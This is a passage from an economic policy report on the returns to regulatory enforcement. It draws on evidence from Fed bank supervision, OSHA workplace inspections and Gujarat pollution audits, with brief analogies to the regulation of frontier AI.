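| No shift to large banks after 2008 | −1.10 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| One national pool of staff | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

Earlier hiring would have reduced distress by about 10% over the period, with the largest gains in 2007 and 2008. An agency that waits for trouble before it recruits will be short of staff when an hour of their time would help most.

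In the simulation, the Fed's shift of staff to large banks raised the average bank's risk, because small banks lost more safety than large ones gained. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on how the harm from a bank's distress grows with its size. If harm is proportional to assets, the last column applies and the shift made almost no difference. If distress at a bank ten times as large does more than ten times the harm, as many economists have believed since 2008, the Fed was probably right to move its staff. Even so, small banks became riskier, which nobody would have noticed by watching only the large ones.

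### What one percent more supervision is worth

Eisenbach and colleagues give a rough estimate of the return on an additional dollar of bank supervision. In 2017 the Fed spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation, so 1% more would have cost $16 million. They estimate that 1% more supervisory hours lowers the average probability of failure by 0.012 percentage points. The banking groups under Fed supervision had $19 trillion in assets, and studies estimate that a bankruptcy costs about 12% of assets. Multiplying these figures gives about $270 million a year in avoided bankruptcy costs, or $17 for each additional dollar. Fed supervisors also rely on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Adding 1% to those agencies' budgets as well raises the cost to $47 million and lowers the return to just under $6 for each additional dollar.

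Even a ratio of 6 to 1 is probably too high for the costs it counts. The 0.012 points is an average that gives every bank equal weight, but the calculation applies it to a total made up mostly of giant banks, which rarely fail. In the same paper, the probability of failure is 0.53% a year when banks are weighted equally and 0.08% when they are weighted by assets. At the lower rate, expected bankruptcy costs are only about $1.8 billion a year, so 1% more hours would have to eliminate 15% of them to save $270 million.

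If more hours reduce the probability of failure by the same proportion at banks of every size, the saving is about $41 million, slightly less than the $47 million cost. The paper's simulation of earlier hiring implies a higher return. Failures in that simulation fell by about half as much when weighted by assets as when counted equally, and halving the $270 million saving to reflect this gives a return of about 3 to 1.

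The calculation leaves out the expenses that closer supervision imposes on banks, which would lower the return. Its bankruptcy costs also exclude the jobs and output lost when a banking crisis spreads to the rest of the economy. Preventing those losses is the main reason for supervising large banks. Someone who thinks a crisis costs many times more than the bankruptcies in it could defend a return well above 6 to 1, but the data on hours provide no estimate of that multiple.

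The figure also can't be used to decide how far to expand supervision, because Eisenbach and colleagues assumed how fast returns fall (hours enter the model as a logarithm) rather than estimating it. Their estimate for failures is unreliable for large changes in hours, because it implies that doubling the hours would cut the probability of failure by about one percentage point, which is twice the average probability.

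### A district that lost its supervisors

A political decision in 1983 left the savings and loan associations of five southern and south-western states almost without supervisors. These lenders, also called thrifts, traditionally made home loans, but Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier property investments. The regional office that supervised them, a Federal Home Loan Bank, had to move quickly from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field agents, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

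This comes close to an experiment, because the move was made for better transport links and not because of the thrifts' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche focused on federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules nationwide, and compared those in the affected district with those elsewhere. The unsupervised thrifts raised their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of assets. They also grew much faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look larger. Capital was so thin at the time that modest losses on the additional investments would have brought many of them close to insolvency. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, so the local economy is unlikely to explain it.

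Supervision took about two years to recover. Hiring was slow, and in 1986 the national board sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. A 2017 version of the study found that the thrifts' additional risk-taking stopped after the extra staff arrived, but by then many of the bad loans were already on the books. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), found that the affected thrifts were more likely to fail and that their failures cost more. Officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts, and when they did, more of the bad assets ended up with the government's insurance fund.

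Because staffing fell from normal to almost none, the case shows that a basic level of supervision is worth a great deal, but it is weak evidence on whether a fully staffed office should hire one more person. It is more informative about the timing of cuts. The thrifts changed their behaviour within the two years it took to rebuild the staff, so a temporary saving on supervisors led to lasting losses. The cut also came just after the thrifts had gained new freedoms, when supervisors had the least experience of what could go wrong.

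### Silicon Valley Bank and the failure to act

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Supervisors had already identified problems at the bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. A review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". The review also blamed the bank's managers and weakened regulations, Fortune (2023) reported.

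An agency can therefore fail to find problems or fail to get them fixed, and money helps more with finding them. Suppose supervisors find 80% of the serious problems at banks and get a quarter of those fixed in time, or 20% of the total. Hiring enough examiners to find every problem would raise this share to 25%. Getting banks to fix half of the problems already found would raise it to 40%, perhaps without any new examiners.

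Finding problems and getting them fixed are not entirely separate stages, since following up also takes staff time. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the Fed's inspector general concluded the bank's handover to a new team of examiners went badly, and a thinly staffed agency will find such handovers harder. The data on hours don't show how much this matters, because Eisenbach and colleagues could not distinguish time spent looking for problems from time spent getting them fixed. Their estimates apply to supervisors who act on findings about as often as Fed staff did between 1998 and 2014, so an agency with less authority, or less willingness to use it, would get less from the same hours.

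Officials still disagree about what caused the 2023 bank failures. In February 2026, senators wrote to Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, that several government reviews had already identified the loosening of rules for big banks as a key contributor, and that she had voted for that change (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Fed has nevertheless commissioned an outside review because, according to its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, staff carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope. Bowman said in September that the preliminary results support new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

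### The Federal Reserve's staffing cuts

Bowman has concluded that the Fed needs fewer supervisors with a narrower focus. In October 2025 she told staff that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink from nearly 500 authorised positions to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through retirements, other departures and voluntary redundancy (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%*, 2025). The Fed was already planning to cut its total workforce by about 10% (Zawya, *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%*).

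The stated reasons for the cuts are to improve efficiency and to focus on the risks that can make a bank fail. In the speech *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman pointed to the dozens of open findings at Silicon Valley Bank and argued that "more findings do not equal better supervision". Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, objected that the cuts would make supervisors slower and less forceful, and said the existing capacity had taken nearly a decade to build, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Former regulators told Central Banking that the job losses could make the division less efficient.

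The Silicon Valley Bank case supports Bowman's view that counting findings is a poor way to judge supervision. It is weaker support for having fewer staff, because the review found that staff did not press the bank hard enough, and pressing a bank also takes time. The research on hours can't be used to predict the effect of the cuts, because it covers examiners at the regional Reserve Banks, while the 30% reduction applies to the headquarters division in Washington. That division oversees the regional work, so the effect will depend on whether its remaining staff help examiners act faster or delay them.

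There is more direct support for a later part of the overhaul, Bowman's October 2026 plan to organise Fed supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Eisenbach and colleagues found that staff were persistently scarcer in some of the twelve districts than in others. In their simulation, a single national pool of staff lowered the asset-weighted probability of severe stress by 0.24 percentage points without any new hiring. Five regions could capture part of that gain if staff move to where they are scarce. Bowman also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, which would make severe stress more likely if the banks just below the new thresholds took more risk.

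### Securities regulators across countries

Securities regulators police the sale and trading of shares and bonds, for example by punishing companies that publish false accounts. Investors can also sue, so economists have long argued about whether public officials or private lawsuits do more to protect them. Earlier comparisons between countries mostly measured public enforcement by regulators' formal powers, and found little connection between those powers and the size of a country's financial markets.

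Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, instead measured regulators' budgets relative to the economy and their staff relative to the population. With these measures the result reversed, and countries with better-resourced regulators tended to have larger and more active stock markets. Resources explained differences between markets about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than rules on private liability. This contrast is a good reason to compare regulators by their staff and budgets as well as their legal powers.

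The effect of doubling a regulator's budget is much harder to determine. If every country funded its regulator with a fee of one cent per $100 of shares traded, a country with twice as much trading would have a regulator with twice the budget. Budgets and trading would be perfectly correlated even if the regulators did nothing. Rich countries with honest courts may also have both large markets and well-funded regulators without one causing the other. Researchers can adjust for income and legal tradition, but not for everything that makes investors trust a country.

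The banking studies avoid much of this by comparing firms under the same national rules, where supervision differed because of a district boundary, an examination calendar or an office move. A comparable study of securities regulators would follow the same markets before and after a budget change unrelated to those markets. It would also need a better outcome measure than market size, which grows both when investors feel safe and when they are merely optimistic, and can't be converted into harm avoided per dollar of a regulator's budget.

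## Workplace safety inspections in the United States

American safety inspectors have sometimes chosen workplaces at random, and injuries are common enough to measure. Economists can therefore estimate the harm an inspection prevents with fewer assumptions than they need for bank supervision.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes safety standards and enforces them directly in 29 states. The other 21, including California, run their own agencies. Inspectors check workplaces for hazards, and the agency then issues citations and usually fines. OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). In 2016 the federal agency spent $208 million on enforcement and made 31,948 inspections, while the states made another 43,105, according to Li and Singleton's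 *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017). The federal agency was free to choose the site for fewer than half of its inspections in 2015, because the rest were responses to accidents, complaints, referrals and similar events.

### The California study

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs (about 8% to 51%). This is good evidence that inspections help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

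Levine (2012) told Congress that the study used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit. The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

The agency randomly chose which firms to inspect, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they selected comparison firms by matching on industry, region and number of employees. In its review of the study, the Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, noting that some comparison firms may have been on the agency's list but were not inspected.

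The "no detectable job loss" in the title is a stronger finding for some outcomes than for others. Levine's testimony gives these estimates of the effect of an inspection:

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The firms had 34 employees on average, so the worst case for employment within the interval is a loss of about one job for every six inspections. The study therefore nearly rules out job losses at firms like these, but it could easily have missed a 5% fall in sales. Its evidence on closures is also weak because few firms closed, about 18 (4.4%) of the inspected firms and 23 (5.6%) of the others. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval from 4 percentage points fewer closures to 2 points more, so inspections could have raised the closure rate by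 a third without the study detecting it.

Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reported the researchers' first estimate of the savings, $355,000 per inspection over five years. In testimony a month later, Levine lowered this to about $230,000, using a newer estimate of injury costs. That calculation starts from the average injury cost of $1,786 per American worker per year, triples it because the firms were in dangerous industries, and multiplies by 34 employees. It then assumes that an inspection reduces all of these costs by 26% for five years. If costs instead fell by 9.4%, as injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000.

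### The federal trial

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, gave the same researchers a larger sample and a proper control group. Johnson and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix to their study. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. The workplaces that were not picked formed the control group.

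Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports a sample of 13,251 workplaces and a cost of about $3,400 per inspection. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, each inspection reduced serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) by 4%, or 0.8 injuries over four years. An effect this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Arnold Ventures called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

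The lower estimate does not adjust for later inspections at many workplaces in the control group. Four years after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the software picked and 28% of the others. The picked group had 0.178 fewer serious injuries per workplace per year than the control group. The gap in the share inspected averaged about 50 percentage points over the five years, so each inspection prevented roughly 0.178/0.5 = 0.36 injuries a year, or 1.8 over five years. The 95% interval for this rough five-year estimate is 0.2 to 3.4 injuries, which includes both 0.8 and 2.4.

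AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* put the trial's cost at about $153,000, which would have paid for 45 inspections. The cost was low because OSHA already chose workplaces at random and collected the injury data.

### Evidence from the cutoffs

In a 2019 journal article, Li and Singleton studied the same programme by comparing workplaces with injury rates just above and just below the primary list's cutoff, rather than using the random draw. The two groups were otherwise much the same, but workplaces just above the cutoff were 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected. From the difference in later injuries, Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented 1.8 cases per 100 full-time workers in the following calendar year, a fall of about 20%. They found no effect in later years.

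An effect of 20% is about twice the one in the federal trial, but the two studies measure different things. Li and Singleton's comparison covers only workplaces near the cutoff, in a single year. The trial covers every workplace on the lists and averages over five years, which would make an effect that faded look smaller. Li and Singleton also count injuries that led to lighter duties or a job transfer. They matched inspection records to workplaces by name and address, and missed matches could have inflated their estimate by up to a fifth.

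The results may not conflict. When Johnson and colleagues applied the cutoff method to their own data, they found that serious injuries were about 7% lower just above the cutoff, where the probability of inspection was 31 percentage points higher. Dividing 7% by 0.31 gives an effect of 22% per inspection. The division also triples any error in the 7%, and the resulting 95% interval runs from a slight increase in injuries to a fall of nearly half, which easily includes 9%.

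### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

OSHA's lists were based on each workplace's injury rate two years earlier, and a high rate in one year can be bad luck. In Li and Singleton's data, workplaces above the cutoff went from an average of 19.1 injuries per 100 workers to 9.5 four years later, although fewer than a third of them had an inspection under the programme. Injury rates also miss firms that under-report injuries and firms with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, as The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) points out.

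Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test other ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. One model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, using its past injuries, industry, size, location, credit record and history of complaints. Another estimated which kinds of workplace an inspection made the most difference to. The researchers trained both models on a random half of the workplaces in the trial. They then used each model to choose workplaces from the other half, and compared the chosen workplaces that had been drawn for inspection in the trial with those that had not. They repeated this 250 times with different random halves.

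*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that, with the same number of inspections, OSHA would have prevented 2.2 times as many injuries as it did if it had inspected the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and simply choosing those with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many. The largest of these gains would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

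The workplaces with the most expected injuries may not be the ones where inspections would prevent the most. Suppose a warehouse will have 20 injuries, mostly back strains that an inspector can do little about, and a factory will have 10, many of them from unguarded machines. If an inspection prevents 2% of the injuries at the warehouse and 10% at the factory, it prevents 0.4 injuries at the warehouse and 1 at the factory, so an inspector should visit the factory first. The difference mattered little for OSHA, probably because workplaces with many injuries usually have more that an inspector can prevent. OSHA could have achieved most of the gain with a rule simple enough to explain to employers.

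These multiples probably overstate what OSHA could gain from a fixed budget. The programme ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the alternatives ranked them by total injuries, which favours large sites. Large sites take longer to inspect, so the same number of inspections would need more staff. Better targeting also can't improve the inspections that follow complaints and accidents. Some employers might hide injuries to stay off the list if they learned the new rule. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of this under the old programme, but its cutoffs usually changed every year and were hard to predict.

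Even so, a rule that prevents almost twice as many injuries is worth about as much as doubling the inspection budget, and costs far less. Regulators of frontier AI will find it harder to develop such a rule. OSHA's models were trained on data from thousands of workplaces that each had several serious injuries a year. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and the accidents that matter most have not happened yet.

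### Publicity in place of inspections

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces with large fines, usually at least $40,000. Workplaces fined slightly less had committed similar violations but got no press release, so they serve as a comparison group. Using this cutoff, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that after a press release about one workplace, other employers improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance.

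Violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, and by less at those up to 50 kilometres away, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association, so violations within 5 kilometres fell more than they typically would have if inspectors had visited each workplace.

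The figure of 210 is much less certain than the finding that publicity works. Johnson's 2017 draft estimated the equivalent as "at least 40" inspections, and he told Safety+Health for *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that the 210 figure depended on some assumptions. At $6,500 each (the 2016 enforcement budget divided by the number of inspections), 40 to 210 inspections would cost $260,000 to $1.4 million.

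Publicity can only partly replace inspectors, because they must first find serious violations to publicize. Its effect also depends on whether anyone can punish the employer for bad news. In the 2017 draft, compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers could use the information to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Publishing an AI company's safety failures would presumably work best if its customers, employees or investors were willing to act on them.

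The threat of inspection had no such effect in the Site-Specific Targeting programme. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cutoff had as many injuries as those just below it, although their risk of inspection had been much higher. But OSHA did not tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they had no reason to react. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an announced threat would reduce injuries.

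### What employers pay

Employers' groups object mainly to the cost of regulation. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) cites the US Chamber of Commerce for opponents' argument that regulation causes job losses and reduces profits. Watson tested this argument by comparing plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine.

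Plants with fines below $100 per worker had about 5% higher employment afterwards, and their probability of closing was half that of unfined plants. Plants with higher fines had about 1% lower employment, and their probability of closing rose by 70%. The baseline probability was about 1%, so the increase was fewer than one additional closure per hundred plants. Heavily fined plants also had to pay new employees 4.4% more, which Watson attributes to damage to the plants' reputation.

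Watson attributes this to differences in how much hazards cost to fix. Protecting workers from lead often takes little more than washing contaminated clothing, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride requires air filtration and continuing monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. An inspection may help managers who had overlooked a cheap fix and hurt those who had avoided an expensive one. The absence of average job losses in California could therefore hide gains at some firms and losses at others. However, plants with heavy fines may have been in worse shape to begin with, in ways that Watson's matching did not capture.

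### The return on an inspection dollar

According to the published estimate, each inspection in the federal trial produced a benefit of about $125,000, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA. The estimate comes from multiplying the 2.4 injuries prevented per inspection by the cost of a serious injury to employers, workers and the rest of society, which Johnson and colleagues put at $53,529 in 2018 dollars. The return varies considerably with how many injuries are prevented and which costs are included.

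| | 0.8 injuries prevented | 1.8 injuries prevented | 2.4 injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per inspection | $43,000 | $96,000 | $128,000 |
| Return if an inspection costs $3,400 | 13 | 28 | 38 |
| Return if an inspection costs $6,500 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Same, after $20,000 of compliance costs | 3.5 | 12 | 17 |

The $6,500 is an average over all federal inspections. The inspections in the trial were at larger workplaces and may have cost more. The $20,000 is an invented figure for what an employer spends on fixing hazards, which nobody has measured well. Li and Singleton calculated that inspecting a workplace with 40 employees does more harm than good if compliance costs exceed a threshold of between $7,800 and $43,700, depending on the value placed on an injury. Their calculation leaves out wider savings such as lower social insurance payments. The table omits fines because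 they are transfers.

A return of around 12 to 1 is therefore a reasonable central estimate, though the uncertainty in the trial alone allows anything from a loss to more than 20 to 1. The estimate is similar to the 12 to 1 return on tax audits of high earners, but it measures harm avoided rather than revenue.

Because the draw was random, this is also a marginal return, at least for a modest expansion. The workplaces that inspectors did not reach were on average the same as those they did, so visiting more of them should prevent about as many injuries per visit. A larger expansion would bring in safer workplaces. Injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer averaged 12.8 per 100 workers on the primary list, 7.0 on the secondary list and 2.3 across all private workplaces. Inspections had a similar percentage effect at the cutoffs for both lists. If that effect is the same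 everywhere, an inspection on the secondary list prevents a little over half as many injuries as one on the primary list at a workplace of the same size.

The average injury rate in the trial was about 10. Inspecting an equally large workplace with the national average rate would prevent about $21,000 of harm, compared with $96,000 in the trial. That is about three times the inspector's cost of $6,500, but if the employer spent $20,000 on compliance, only about $1,000 of the benefit would be left to cover the inspector. OSHA could therefore justify many more inspections of dangerous workplaces, but the case for inspecting ordinary ones depends on how much employers have to spend afterwards.

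## Pollution inspections and auditors in Gujarat

OSHA's random inspections prevented many injuries partly because the agency picked the workplaces from lists of dangerous ones. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, inspectors made extra visits to randomly selected polluting factories, but pollution barely changed.

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces limits on air and water pollution at about 20,000 plants. From 2009 to 2011 it worked with four economists on two overlapping experiments. One doubled the number of inspections, and the other changed who chose and paid the private auditors who measure pollution at some of the plants.

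### Doubling the number of inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 960 plants into two equal groups, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board inspected one group about twice as often as usual (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Before the experiment, the board visited each plant about 1.2 times a year, and about 40% of plants received fewer visits than the rules required (Duflo and colleagues, *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*, 2018). Inspectors still chose where to make their usual visits, but the extra visits followed a random schedule.

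The additional visits uncovered many violations. Treated plants were twice as likely to be cited, but the board was no more likely to penalise them, according to the summary of Duflo and colleagues' replication data.

In a survey at the end of the experiment, 61.4% of pollution readings were within the legal limit at plants that neither experiment had affected. The additional inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 7.8). The improvement came mainly from plants that moved from just above the limit to just below it, according to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*.

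Average pollution fell by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the interval around that estimate runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.15. A standard deviation is the typical spread of readings for a pollutant, and using it as the unit lets researchers combine different pollutants. The estimate is for plants that did not also get a letter reminding them of the limits. The letter had no detectable effect either. The inspections do not seem to have driven plants out of business, since 12.3% of the treated plants closed, compared with 13.5% of the others.

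### Penalties for the worst polluters

The plants could have polluted less, because most have installed the treatment equipment the board requires, and it works well when they run it. But running it costs money, so whether a plant does so depends on what it expects to happen after an inspection.

An inspector visited one plant in September 2008, and the board ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but after more visits the board ordered it to close again in May. The board lifted the order in June, after the plant changed its production process. Most inspections have no such consequences. Even when the latest pollution reading was more than five times the legal limit, the board's next step was to leave the plant alone about 70% of the time, according to the data in Duflo and colleagues' supplement.

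When the board did act, it reserved its harshest measures for extreme cases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the board's actions against plants with pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its actions against plants above ten times the limit.

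Duflo and colleagues built a model of how plants respond to these penalties. In simplified form, a plant runs its equipment if

*N* × *D* > *c*.

*N* is the number of inspections the plant expects in a year, and *c* is the yearly cost of running the equipment. *D* is how much running the equipment lowers the penalties the plant expects from each inspection. The researchers inferred the cost of a penalty from what plants did to avoid one. New equipment cost about $17,000 on average, so a plant that bought it instead of ignoring the board must have expected ignoring the board to cost more.

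Suppose running the equipment costs $4,000 a year. A plant that expects one visit a year will run it if *D* is above $4,000, and one that expects two visits will run it if *D* is above $2,000. Doubling inspections from one to two therefore changes the behaviour only of plants with a *D* between $2,000 and $4,000. A plant slightly over the limit might have a *D* of $100, because the board hardly ever closes such plants, and it would run the equipment only if it expected more than 40 visits a year. A plant that would be extremely dirty without its equipment might have a *D* of $20,000, so one visit is enough.

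Few plants in Gujarat seem to have been in the middle range. According to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, the board would not penalise an average plant even if it inspected the plant every day. If so, *D* is close to zero for most plants, and hiring more inspectors would do little until the board changed its penalties.

### What the inspectors already knew

The board's own inspectors more often visited the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the dirtiest-looking plants may receive ten discretionary visits a year, while half of all plants receive less than one. The random visits found many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because inspectors were already visiting most of those.

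In the model, an inspection the board chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. Each inspection added at random would therefore reduce pollution only about a third as much as the board's average existing inspection.

Duflo and colleagues expect that the additional visits would have reduced pollution more if the board had chosen which plants to visit, instead of visiting plants at random, but they did not test this. The factor of three is an average over all the visits the board chooses. An additional visit would go either to a plant that inspectors already visit often or to one they suspect less, so it would probably achieve less than that average, though more than a random visit.

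There is direct evidence that inspectors' judgement contained useful information. In the year after the final survey, plants with readings above five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than plants within it, when the average plant received 1.4. The board had never seen the survey readings, and the difference remained after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the board's own recent readings. Inspectors apparently knew things about these plants that were not in the files, although the estimated difference is imprecise (95% interval about 0 to 1.3).

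Their information was still poor, because they had to judge a year's pollution from a few spot checks of about half an hour each. Simulations in the supplement suggest that better information increases the number of plants worth inspecting. A board that can observe only 15% of the variation in pollution should concentrate its visits on a few plants it suspects of extreme pollution. If it can observe 60%, it should spread its visits more widely, because some moderately dirty plants would clean up cheaply if they expected a visit.

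Discretion also creates a risk of corruption, because an official who decides whom to inspect can ask for a bribe. Lecture slides from IGC (2023), an economic research centre, quote Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's 2011 warning that enforcing environmental standards must not bring back the "License Permit Raj", India's old system of permits. Keeping a small share of visits random would limit officials' power and show what their chosen inspections miss. The IRS uses its random audits in a similar way.

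### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

The board relies on private auditors as well as its own inspectors. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified firm that visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the board. As safeguards, a team can audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can withdraw the certificate of a firm that files false reports. But the plant chooses the firm and pays it.

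Duflo and colleagues found that plants under this system paid about $480 for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost the auditor about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

To check the auditors' reports, staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

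### Changing the auditors' incentives

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of $900 from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

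The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from selecting more honest firms.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution at these plants fell through the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. But the reform still needed them, because the old fee was too low to cover an honest audit.

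About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. The plants with those readings had the most to fear from the board once it had accurate reports. Honest audits also exposed many plants slightly over the limit, but those plants did not respond much.

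The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. It is also smaller and no longer statistically significant among plants that filed an audit. They suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing one.

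Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, a return of 5.6 to 1. The costs include the plants' spending on new equipment but not the cost of running it, so the true return is probably lower. The benefit figure also depends on estimates of pollution damage that may not apply to Gujarat.

### Comparing the two experiments

The experiments overlapped, so the final survey measured both reforms in the same way. The table shows the percentage of pollution readings below each level and how each reform changed that percentage.

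| | Neither reform (%) | Change with more inspections (points) | Change with reformed audits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the legal limit | 61.4 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| Below twice the limit | 81.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Below five times the limit | 92.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Below ten times the limit | 97.5 | 0.0 | +1.7 |

More inspections reduced pollution only around the legal limit, while the reformed audits seem to have eliminated most readings above ten times the limit. But none of these changes is significant at the 5% level, and the audit column is a rough comparison because it includes plants that did not need an audit.

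The difference in average pollution is also not enough on its own to conclude that better audits work better than more inspections. The reformed audits reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations and the additional inspections by 0.02, but a rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The evidence on why the results differed is stronger. Additional inspections led to more citations but no more penalties, so they gave most plants no reason to change. The audit reform sharply reduced false reporting, and the plants that cleaned up were those the board was most likely to punish. Independent auditors and accurate readings therefore reduced pollution only where plants also faced a credible penalty.

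Plants that had both reforms complied no better than those with reformed audits alone, although this estimate is imprecise too. A regulator whose auditors invent their readings would probably do better to fund honest audits before more inspections. Auditors who check an AI company's compute figures would have the same conflict of interest if the company chose and paid them.

### Lessons for other regulators

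Honest reports may have worked in Gujarat because the board was willing to act on them. In the year before the audit experiment, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the study. Plants would have had little reason to respond to accurate audits if the board had never punished anyone.

Pollution is also easy to measure again. A technician can take another sample at the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers, so auditors can be paid for accuracy. Paying for accuracy is harder when an audit depends on judgement, as with a bank's loans or the safety of an AI system, because two honest experts may disagree.

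The audit market was unusual too, with 42 firms competing for small plants in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with a few large firms, though they note that it did not do so reliably in the United States. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Their experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the staff who checked the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

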